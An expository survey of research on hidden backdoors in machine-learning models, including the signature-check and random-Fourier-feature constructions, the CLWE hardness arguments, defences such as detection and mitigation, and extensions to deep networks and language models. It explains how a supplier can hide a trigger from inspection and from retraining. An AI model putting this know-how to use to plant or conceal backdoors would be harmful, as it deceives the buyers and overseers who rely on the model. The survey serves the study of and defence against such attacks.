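# Backdoors in machine-learning models: when detection or removal is possible

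## What a backdoor is and what defence can mean

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that alters the model's behaviour on inputs carrying a hidden trigger and leaves its behaviour nearly unchanged on all others. The problem arises when one party trains a model and another relies on it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data (applications that Snoogle never saw) and finds the accuracy it paid for. But Snoogle has built in a mechanism that approves any application after a slight alteration, say to the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells the right alterations to customers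 as a "profile-cleaning" service.

The bank's test is a valid measure of accuracy, but a random sample contains few inputs that carry the trigger. If one ordinary application in a billion carries it by accident, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 1-in-100,000 chance of including one. Even then, the bank would see only a single wrong answer among the many that any imperfect classifier gives.

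The trigger may be one particular input, or a feature that someone can add to any input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate both kinds with a tax office that buys a model to screen returns. The supplier might keep a secret list of favoured people whose returns always pass. Or it might design the model so that a fraudulent return passes if its address is rewritten slightly, for example from "East 64th Street" to "E 64th St." Working out which rewriting will succeed requires a secret key.

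A clean model is, loosely, the one the buyer should have received, but researchers define it in different ways. In the 2022 paper, a model is clean if it comes from an honest run of an agreed training procedure. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, starts from a particular function f. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that differs from it on the trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall. The output of f on the trigger then counts as the right answer, even if f was mistaken there. The tax-office paper sets a weaker requirement. The defender must end up with a model that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplier cheated.

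A supplier can insert a backdoor in several ways. The most studied is poisoning, which means putting altered examples into the training data. In one of the first attacks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) poisoned a street-sign classifier so that it labelled a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. A supplier can also leave the data and the training algorithm unaltered and tamper only with the random numbers from which training starts, or directly edit the finished model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, also includes malicious code in the training software.

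The attacker's route matters because many defences cover only one. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that, for image models, screening the training data does nothing against someone who edits the weights afterwards. For language models, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, the further training a buyer does for its own task, easily overwrites backdoors introduced through poisoned data, while those written directly into the weights tend to survive. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker modify the model in any way, so a defence that works in their setting works against every route.

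### Three jobs for a defender

The bank could try three kinds of defence. In static detection, it inspects or tests the classifier to decide whether it has a backdoor, before any suspect application has arrived. In runtime detection, it decides whether a given application activates a backdoor. In mitigation, it tries to get safe decisions, or a clean classifier, whether or not anyone has found a backdoor.

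A small example shows how they differ. Suppose an application is a string of 100 bits, and the honest rule approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000. Snoogle delivers a classifier that follows this rule but also approves one specific application with a stated income of 12,000. If the bank can only test the classifier on applications, static detection is practically impossible. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible applications, so a year of testing at a million per second would give the bank roughly one chance in 4 × 10¹⁶ of finding that application.

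Before the bad application arrives, the bank has run the classifier on a few hundred random applications and noticed that approvals begin at about 40,000. When the classifier approves the bad application at 12,000, the bank therefore flags it. Mitigation is just as easy, since the bank can discard the classifier and apply the cut-off it has inferred. The backdoor completely defeats static detection, but it doesn't prevent the bank from detecting the bad application when it arrives or from mitigating the backdoor.

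The bank succeeds because it knows the honest rule is a simple cut-off on income. If the honest classifier could have been any function of those 100 bits, an approval at 12,000 would not be evidence of a backdoor. What a defender can achieve therefore depends on how rich the class of possible honest models is, and most of the theory is an attempt to make that dependence exact.

Runtime detection and mitigation are closely related. For a classifier with two possible outputs, a defender who can work out the clean model's answer to an input can also detect the trigger, by comparing that answer with the suspect model's. Conversely, a defender who detects a trigger can flip the suspect model's answer to recover the clean one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues distinguish local mitigation, which yields a safe answer for one input at a time, from global mitigation, which yields a whole clean model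 and can require far more resources.

Christiano and colleagues studied runtime detection because the 2022 paper had already proved that static detection can be impossible. They argue that runtime detection is enough when the attacker has only one opportunity to modify the model, since waiting for the input effectively lets the defender move after the attacker. However, the defender must check every input, usually under time pressure, and can detect the backdoor only once somebody is using it.

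Abad and colleagues distinguish offline defences, which are applied before the model is used and have no deadline, from online defences, which work while it is running. Nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed start from a finished model, which is the bank's situation.

### What the defender can see

A defender with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A defender with white-box access has the model's full description, including its weights. In the theoretical papers, these terms describe only the defender's powers, but much of the experimental literature also applies them to the attacker's.

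A warm-up construction from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues shows how much a defender's access to the model can matter. They add a small component to a neural network that computes an n-bit checksum of the input and compares it with a secret n-bit string. If the two match, the component determines the network's output. Any fixed input matches a randomly chosen secret with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so for large n a black-box tester will almost never trigger the component. Yet someone who knows the secret can make any input match by changing a small number of its coordinates. A white-box defender will find the component by reading the network.

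A defender with white-box access can do everything a defender with black-box access can, because having the weights lets them run the model as often as they like. A backdoor that survives white-box inspection is therefore a stronger result for the attacker than one that survives only queries, while a defence is stronger if it needs only queries. The defences in the tax-office paper are all black-box, while the defender in the Alignment Research Center's paper has white-box access.

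### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model nobody has tampered with. An application that carries Snoogle's trigger looks much the same, since it is also a slightly altered input that gets a different answer. Gu and colleagues distinguish the two by origin, comparing adversarial examples to bugs in an honest model and describing a backdoor as something an attacker introduces. The attacker's search also differs, since someone making an adversarial example keeps the model fixed and looks for a similar input, while someone planting a backdoor looks for a similar model.

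Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list four differences between the backdoors they construct and naturally occurring adversarial examples. A supplier can plant a backdoor even where honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples. Using the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone may find an adversarial example. Verifying that the supplier ran the prescribed algorithm gives no protection if the supplier controlled the random numbers. Finally, the backdoor can work with a much smaller change to the input. For an input with d coordinates, natural adversarial examples typically require a change of size around √d, while the backdoor requires only about d raised to some small power. With a million coordinates and a power of 0.1, and ignoring constants, these sizes are roughly 1,000 for natural adversarial examples and 4 for the backdoor.

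The point about the key is weaker than the others. In one of their own constructions, the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding a fixed vector to the input, so anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the trigger and reuse it.

### The theory behind the proofs

Proofs about backdoors use ideas from learning theory and cryptography. Learning theory measures how rich a class of functions is and how many examples it takes to learn one of them. Cryptography supplies problems that are too hard to solve in practice.

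The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the richness of a class of functions by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which output 1 for every number at or above some cut-off and 0 below it, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Intervals, which output 1 between two end points and 0 outside them, have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right.

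A class of functions can be very large and still have a small VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues mention the functions that output 1 on exactly one n-bit string and 0 on all others. There are 2ⁿ such functions, but none outputs 1 on two different strings, so the VC dimension is again 1.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning from examples. A learner receives random inputs with their correct labels and must, with a chosen probability, produce a rule whose error rate is below a chosen level. It must do this whatever function in a given class produced the labels and whatever distribution the inputs come from.

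The learner can estimate the income cut-off as the lowest approved income in its sample. This rule is wrong only for applicants whose incomes fall between the true cut-off and the estimate. They make up more than 1% of all applicants only if none of the m examples came from the 1% of applicants just above the true cut-off, which happens with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. That probability falls below 1% at m = 459, so 459 labelled applications are enough to be 99% sure that the rule is at least 99% accurate. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

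The VC dimension does not determine how long the computation takes. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. At n = 100, n² steps is 10,000 and 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner can PAC learn it in time polynomial in n and in the inverses of the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. A learner with unlimited time can learn some classes from a modest number of examples, but under standard assumptions no efficient learner can learn them.

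Time limits also enter the definition of "undetectable". Picture a test A that receives a model, either from honest training or from the backdooring procedure, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(clean model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|.

A test that ignores the model has advantage 0, and a perfect test has advantage 1. A backdoor is undetectable if the two sources of models are computationally indistinguishable, which means that every polynomial-time test has an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. Here n is a security parameter, such as the length of the attacker's secret key.

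Without a time limit, the largest advantage any test can achieve is the total variation distance between the two sources. For example, a single toss of a fair coin and a single toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. The best test outputs 1 on heads, which gives an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the distance between honest and backdoored models is negligible, the backdoor is statistically undetectable, however much computing power the test uses.

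Two distributions can be statistically far apart even when no efficient test can tell them from each other. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is an efficient program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. A generator that stretches 100 bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. Its output is therefore at a total variation distance of almost 1 from true randomness, and a tester with unlimited time could check whether any seed produces a given string. Yet if the generator is secure, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing as the lengths grow. Similarly, a backdoor that is undetectable only in the computational sense leaves evidence of tampering in the model, but extracting that evidence takes too long.

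Whether the gap exists depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplication is the usual candidate. It is easy to calculate that 10,007 × 10,009 = 100,160,063, but harder to recover the two primes from the product. With every published method on an ordinary computer, the effort needed to recover them grows steeply with the number of digits. One-way functions are enough to build secure pseudorandom generators and digital signatures. The 2022 paper uses digital signatures to construct a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can find.

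Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes that question as still open in late November 2026, with most computer scientists expecting that P and NP differ. Even a proof that they differ would not be enough for cryptography, because a one-way function must be hard to invert on random instances, and a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy on random ones.

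## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from inspection

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results that depend on an exact definition of what it means to hide a backdoor. The first is that if one-way functions exist, a supplier can put a backdoor into any classifier, and no efficient tester will find it by submitting inputs. The second requires a more specific assumption, which concerns the geometry of lattices. Under that assumption, a supplier who uses one well-known training method can hide a backdoor even from a buyer who reads every weight.

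### The definition

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train. It takes labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h that labels each input 1 or −1. A backdoor adds two more efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor also takes examples from D. It returns a classifier h̃ and a secret string bk, the backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key. It returns an input x′ within a fixed distance γ of x, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

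In the loan example, Snoogle runs Backdoor once, delivers h̃ to the bank and keeps bk. It then runs Activate for each customer who pays. The distance can be the number of coordinates that change or the ordinary length of the change. Activate must succeed on every input in some specified set, which ideally contains all possible inputs. For a model that outputs a number between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target value and pushes the output towards it.

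The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The guarantee is black-box or white-box depending on what access the test has to the classifier. In both cases, the test's designer may know exactly how Backdoor works but not the key. A proof of undetectability therefore covers tests that nobody has invented yet, which an experiment with existing detectors cannot do.

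It follows that h̃ must be about as accurate on D as an honest classifier, because otherwise measuring accuracy on a random sample would be a successful test. White-box undetectability also requires training to use random numbers. If a given training set could lead to only one honest model, a buyer with the data could detect the backdoor by rerunning the training and comparing the weights.

### A signature check beside the classifier

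The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for verifying signatures. It is secure if nobody without the secret key can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as a message w, a single bit y and a block σ of n bits. The backdoored classifier is

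h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Someone with the signing key chooses the answer they want, sets y accordingly, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the last block. This changes at most n + 1 bits, so with 512-bit signatures, at most 513 bits of a million-bit input change.

Suppose a tester finds an input on which h and h̃ differ. According to the formula, they can differ only where σ is a valid signature, so the tester has produced a valid signature without the signing key. A forger could therefore take someone's public verification key, build h̃ around it, run the tester and copy the signature from the input the tester finds. The forger would succeed exactly as often as the tester, so if the signature scheme is secure, the tester's chance of success is negligible.

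The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, because the backdoored model answers every query as h would unless the query happens to contain a valid signature.

The argument also works against a tester who can read h̃, because the only key in its description is the public verification key. Reading the network therefore reveals that there is a backdoor but, unlike with the checksum in the previous section, doesn't help the tester trigger it.

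The construction needs only one-way functions, which Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel showed around 1990 are enough to build secure signatures. It applies to every training procedure, including any that produces classifiers without adversarial examples. No efficient tester could distinguish such a classifier from its backdoored version by querying the two, so queries alone cannot certify that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is robust.

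### What an observer can learn from triggered inputs

If a bank studied triggered applications made with the checksum construction, it would immediately find the secret string, which is the checksum of any triggered input. The signature construction is non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones. Each signature covers the rest of the application, so a signature that Snoogle sold to one customer is useless on another customer's form. Resubmitting an identical application does work, but the definition of non-replicability doesn't count that as a success.

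An honest classifier may already have adversarial examples that anyone can find, so the formal definition of non-replicability compares two observers. Alice has the model and can request triggered versions of inputs she chooses, while Bob has only the model. Each tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient strategy Alice could use, Bob has an efficient strategy that succeeds almost as often.

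To prove this for signatures, Bob generates his own signing and verification keys and replaces the verification key in the model with his own. He can then make triggered inputs himself, so he can run Alice's strategy and answer all her requests. Her strategy cannot forge a signature, so any new pair it finds must exploit an ordinary weakness of h, and the model that Snoogle delivered has the same weakness.

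### What a reader of the network sees

The construction does not disguise the signature check, so a buyer who inspects the network may recognise a verification circuit running alongside the classifier. The buyer can then delete the circuit without finding a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of the backdoor that would be harder to spot. It uses a lattice-based signature scheme whose check fits into four layers of simple units, so adding it to a deep network need not make the network deeper. They thought the result looked more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it was undetectable. They also doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs to hide how they work, would be enough to make such a proof possible, though a later construction does use it.

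*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working signature backdoor for image classifiers. Its main drawback was that processing the signatures took considerable computation. A buyer who knew how fast the honest network should run might notice the delay. The theorem does not cover such delays because the black-box definition is based only on the model's answers.

### Hiding a direction in random weights

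To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a training method called random Fourier features. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced it in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify inputs by their similarity to known examples. The network has a single hidden layer of m units:

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here sgn gives the sign of the sum, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates of gᵢ and x. The trainer draws every coordinate of every gᵢ from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and every bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. The gᵢ and bᵢ then stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

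The attacker changes only how the vectors gᵢ are drawn. They choose a secret vector k, the backdoor key, and draw each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as −3.5, 0.5 or 2.5. They trigger the backdoor by adding k to the input.

If ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 for a unit, its cosine is cos(36°), or about 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 2.5, adding k to the input raises 0.1 to 2.6. The two whole turns don't affect the cosine, but the remaining half turn changes it to cos(216°), or about −0.81. The same happens at every unit, though the number of whole turns varies. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the label flips.

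This works for any output weights, so the attacker can train them honestly on clean data, even with a method designed to make the model robust.

The inner products are only approximately half-integers, so the new sum is not exactly the negative of the old one, and an input whose original sum was extremely close to zero might keep its label. The proof therefore assumes that, after training, every input is at least some minimum distance from the decision boundary. If only some inputs meet that condition, the guarantee covers only those.

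### Why the direction is hard to find

The vectors gᵢ must look like ordinary Gaussian vectors to anyone without the key. The evidence that they do comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, in which a solver has to tell two sources of data apart. Both sources produce pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. One source draws z uniformly between 0 and 1. The other computes

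z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret vector of length 1, γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d (unrelated to the distance γ in the definition of a backdoor), e is a little Gaussian noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part.

The backdoor uses only those vectors y for which z is close to ½. Their inner product with γs is then close to a half-integer, so γs can serve as the key. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". With d = 100 and γ = 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the whole cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows s can see the layers immediately, but along almost any other direction the points appear to follow a bell curve.

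A key that alters every coordinate of the input would be easy to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hide the pancakes in a small random subset of the coordinates and fill the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. If inputs have a million coordinates and the subset has 100, the key alters only those 100 and has length 20. The drawback is that the security guarantee then relies on the hardness of CLWE in 100 dimensions instead of a million.

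The proof of undetectability shows how any efficient detector could be used to distinguish Gaussian vectors from pancake vectors. Suppose an efficient detector could tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, given the weights and the training data. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights in the usual way and run the detector on the resulting network. Gaussian vectors would produce an honestly trained network and pancake vectors a backdoored one, so the detector's output would reveal which kind they were. The argument covers every efficient detector, including spectral methods, which search for directions in which data vary unusually.

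CLWE is probably hard because of its connection to lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Finding even an approximately shortest non-zero vector in a lattice appears to be very difficult in many dimensions. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice. Random instances of CLWE are therefore hard if no efficient quantum algorithm can solve these problems on the hardest lattices.

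Later work gives stronger evidence that CLWE is hard. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) gives a direct reduction to CLWE from ordinary Learning With Errors, a standard basis for encryption, and extends the worst-case guarantee to non-quantum algorithms. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) uses a version of that reduction in which the secret direction involves only a few coordinates. It concludes that if Learning With Errors is as hard as usually believed, solving CLWE in dimension ℓ takes time roughly ℓ raised to the power γ², close to the running time of a simple known algorithm.

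The new quantum attack on lattice problems that Anthropic discovered in November 2026 does not undermine the assumption. It exploits the extra algebraic structure of certain lattices, while the CLWE theorem needs lattice problems to be hard only on some lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, says Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The panel considers the findings as a whole meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices are secure.

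### Trying it out, and what the key is worth

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with standard numerical software. In their main experiment, inputs had 64 coordinates, ten of which carried the secret, and the network had 1,200 hidden units. Accuracy was 68.8% with the backdoor and 68.4% without it. The key flipped 87% of predictions at first, and up to 99.9% when they placed the inner products closer to half-integers. Six statistical comparisons of the weights and outputs showed no significant difference between networks with and without the backdoor.

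The experiment confirms that the trigger works. It is weak evidence that the trigger is hidden, because the comparisons were general-purpose statistical tests rather than attempts to solve CLWE. Collins and colleagues warn that the dimensions they used may be too small to offer any cryptographic security.

The paper also reports that adding a random vector in place of the key flipped about 49% of predictions, and treats this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the right key. But the figure also suggests that someone without the key could flip most predictions by trying a few random vectors and keeping one that works.

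In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa make a similar criticism, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They point out that the 2022 paper does not address whether outsiders can find adversarial examples as strong as those the key provides. For the random Fourier feature construction, outsiders can efficiently find stronger ones.

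The network formula suggests why. Adding a random vector of length ½ to the input typically shifts each cosine's angle by about half a turn in an unpredictable direction, so the new features are almost unrelated to the old ones. Unless training has made the classifier unusually smooth, its new label is close to random. The key in the example above has length 20, forty times the length of this random vector.

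So the key gives less power than the theorem seems to imply. It is still useful to a fraudulent customer who can submit only one application and cannot experiment on the bank's model, because the same shift works on almost every input at the first attempt. But as the previous section explained, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. Collins and colleagues add that a bank with logs might notice the same offset recurring across unrelated applications, even though nothing in the model looks wrong.

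The result also covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay random, whereas modern networks have many layers and train them all. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the result is hard to extend. When the weights of a model without a backdoor come from a known random distribution, that distribution provides a clear standard for judging whether a backdoored model is indistinguishable from it, but nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained network's weights. In a deep network, the attacker's signal must also survive through all the later layers.

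### The same idea in a ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box construction to show that the approach does not depend on cosines. It uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages these outputs and outputs 1 if the average exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer again draws the hidden weights from a standard Gaussian.

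The attacker picks a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates and draws the weights with slightly greater variance along it. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the values entering the ReLU units. Because these units discard negative values and keep positive ones, a wider spread raises their average output and can push it over the threshold. The trigger can therefore change −1 to 1 but not 1 to −1.

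Detecting the extra variance is an instance of sparse PCA (principal component analysis), the problem of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves few coordinates. Sparse PCA is presumed hard because another problem, planted clique, is presumed hard. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. Suppose 200 of these people are then all made friends with each other. Their group is far too large to have arisen by chance, so an unlimited search would expose it, but no known efficient method can find it. Known efficient methods need the group to have at least about 1,000 members, the square root of the population.

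Unlike CLWE, planted clique has no proof linking random instances to worst cases. The key also adds little in this construction, because in an honest network of this kind the average is roughly proportional to the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by scaling the input up. The sketch is better evidence that ReLU weights can conceal a secret than that the secret would be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no effort to optimise the construction.

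### Backdoors that survive further training

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor might try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the gradient is zero, meaning that a tiny change to any one weight would not affect the error, gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

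Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite any neural network classifier so that its gradient is zero for every measure of error and every set of training data, which means gradient descent never changes it. The new network computes exactly the same function, is only a constant factor larger and has one extra layer.

The construction puts three copies of the original network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. The final unit's own weights can also change slightly without affecting the result. The unit outputs 1 when the votes sum to at least 1.5, but the copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3 and any threshold between those values would give the same results. Since a small change to any single weight leaves the output the same, every component of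 the gradient is zero.

The theorem does not show that backdoors survive fine-tuning in general. It requires each copy to output exactly 0 or 1, because with graded outputs a small change in one copy could affect the result. The construction also doesn't hide the three copies, so a buyer who inspects the network can keep one, discard the vote and train normally.

The signature backdoor often survives gradient descent even without this rewriting. The buyer's training data contain no valid signatures, so the signature check rejects every example. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its output stays at zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that output. Training then adjusts the classifier and leaves the check intact.

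If the buyer retrains only the output weights, the random Fourier feature backdoor remains, because the key flips the features whatever those weights are. Retraining the hidden layer could disable the key by moving the inner products away from half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor can be made to survive retraining, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

### Why a verified training run is not enough

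The bank could insist on supplying the training data and require a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on exactly those data. Such proofs are possible in principle, but producing one takes far more computation than the training alone.

In the random Fourier feature construction, a malicious trainer can backdoor a network while using honest data and following every step of the training algorithm correctly. The trainer changes only the source of the random numbers that fill the hidden layer. Publishing those numbers would not expose the backdoor, because telling them from genuine Gaussian numbers requires solving continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a problem believed to be computationally hard.

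The bank would therefore also need to control the randomness, for example by supplying the random numbers or generating them jointly with Snoogle. This works only if the two sides have agreed on a training procedure in advance. If the bank is paying Snoogle for its expertise as well as its computers, Snoogle chooses the procedure, and the bank has no independent standard of honest training to check Snoogle's work against.

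## Newer constructions for deep networks, and what they assume

The white-box proofs from 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Later constructions work on deeper networks, including trained image classifiers, but each lacks something those proofs had.

### Inputs that collide

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a statistically undetectable backdoor in a deep network, so that even unlimited computing power barely helps a buyer who has all the weights. The network must meet three conditions:

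- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by bounded factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The key is a vector z with n entries, each 1 or −1. Adding z to any input barely changes the network's output, even though it changes every coordinate of the input. Engineers use random compression because it normally preserves distances fairly well, so two inputs that differ in every coordinate should have clearly different outputs. Most backdoors work the opposite way, using a slight change to the input to force a wrong answer.

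Suppose the bank uses Snoogle's network to turn each application into a short list of numbers, and compares lists to check that nobody has altered an application since a clerk approved it. A customer who knows z can change every entry on the form by one unit, or by more using a multiple of z, and still pass the check. But the changes must follow the pattern of pluses and minuses in z, so the customer can't use it to match a fraudulent application to a genuine one of their choice. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide stronger control.

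Honest networks contain such vectors too. There are 2ⁿ candidates for z. The inner product of a random candidate with one row of the matrix is typically around √n, and for small κ it falls within κ√n of zero with probability roughly κ. This happens for all m rows with probability about κᵐ, so the expected number of suitable vectors is about 2ⁿκᵐ. That number is around 1 when κ = 2^(−n/m), and a somewhat larger κ makes suitable vectors plentiful. The attacker picks z first, then draws the rows at random from those whose inner products with z are within κ√n of zero. The matrix would probably have contained a suitable vector anyway, but this way the attacker knows one.

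The disguise isn't perfect, because the procedure is more likely to pick matrices with many suitable vectors. If half of all matrices had 90 suitable vectors and the other half had 110, it would pick from the second half 55% of the time instead of 50%, a total variation distance of 0.05. Most of the proof shows that the number of suitable vectors varies little from one matrix to another. The distance between honest and backdoored networks is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

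A simple test comes close to that limit. Each row has lost almost all its variation in one direction, so the sum of the squared matrix entries, which anyone can compute quickly, is about m lower than it would otherwise be. The test's advantage tends to zero as n/m grows, but too slowly to be cryptographically negligible.

The strength of the backdoor measures how much the key is worth. It is the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with different inputs, divided by the largest gap that the key leaves. Any value above 1 gives the trainer an advantage. For a network with d layers, the proven strength is, up to a constant,

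α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here ε is any positive number, and α is the small number by which the leaky ReLU units multiply negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Each weight matrix after the first may stretch some directions up to γ times as much as others.

With n = 10,000, m = 100 and ten layers, the main term in the distance, √(m/n), is 0.1. The sum-of-squares test has an expected total of 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but the total normally fluctuates by about 1,400, so the test's advantage is only about 0.03. The strength calculation starts with 2^(n/m), which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Ten layers of leaky ReLU units with the usual slope of 0.01 reduce this to 10¹⁰. Dividing by √n and by m (for ε = ½) leaves a strength of about a million if γ is 1.

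The guarantee is sensitive to the later layers. If γ is 2, the strength falls to about 2,500, and if γ is 5 it drops below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues show that much larger distortions are tolerable, but only when n is much larger too.

The calculation also assumes very precise arithmetic. In this example, the key shifts each first-layer output by at most about 10⁻²⁸, whereas rounding the matrix to ordinary 32-bit numbers would shift them by around 10⁻⁶. The key might still work better than anything an outsider could find after such rounding, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

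Bogdanov and colleagues tested the key's advantage on matrices with 100 columns and between 10 and 30 rows. The planted vector gave outputs of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while three search methods run without the key found none shorter than 0.03. A standard lattice algorithm called LLL can find the planted vector if the collision is tight enough, which limits how tight an attacker can make it.

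These collisions are much tighter than the statistical theorem allows. An honest matrix of that size almost certainly contains no vector nearly as good as the planted one, so a tester with unlimited time could tell it from a backdoored one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, but they have not proved it.

They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Its frozen first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier applied to the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful.

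The network produced embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an image, instead of class labels. A network that outputs ten class scores would have to compress the data again after the first layer, which the second condition forbids. The theorem therefore does not cover most ordinary classifiers. It also does not cover networks that train their first layer or use standard ReLU units.

An honest trainer can use the same theorem to prove that they trained a network. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it by running the network on z and on the all-zero input to see whether the outputs nearly coincide. Nobody else can efficiently produce such a vector, even from the full weights. Once z is revealed, others can copy it, so the method works only once. For repeated use, the trainer would need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without disclosing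 it.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks and to language models. They convert a network into a Boolean circuit, insert a backdoor and convert the circuit back into a network. Indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works, makes a backdoor that queries can't detect also undetectable to someone who can read the weights.

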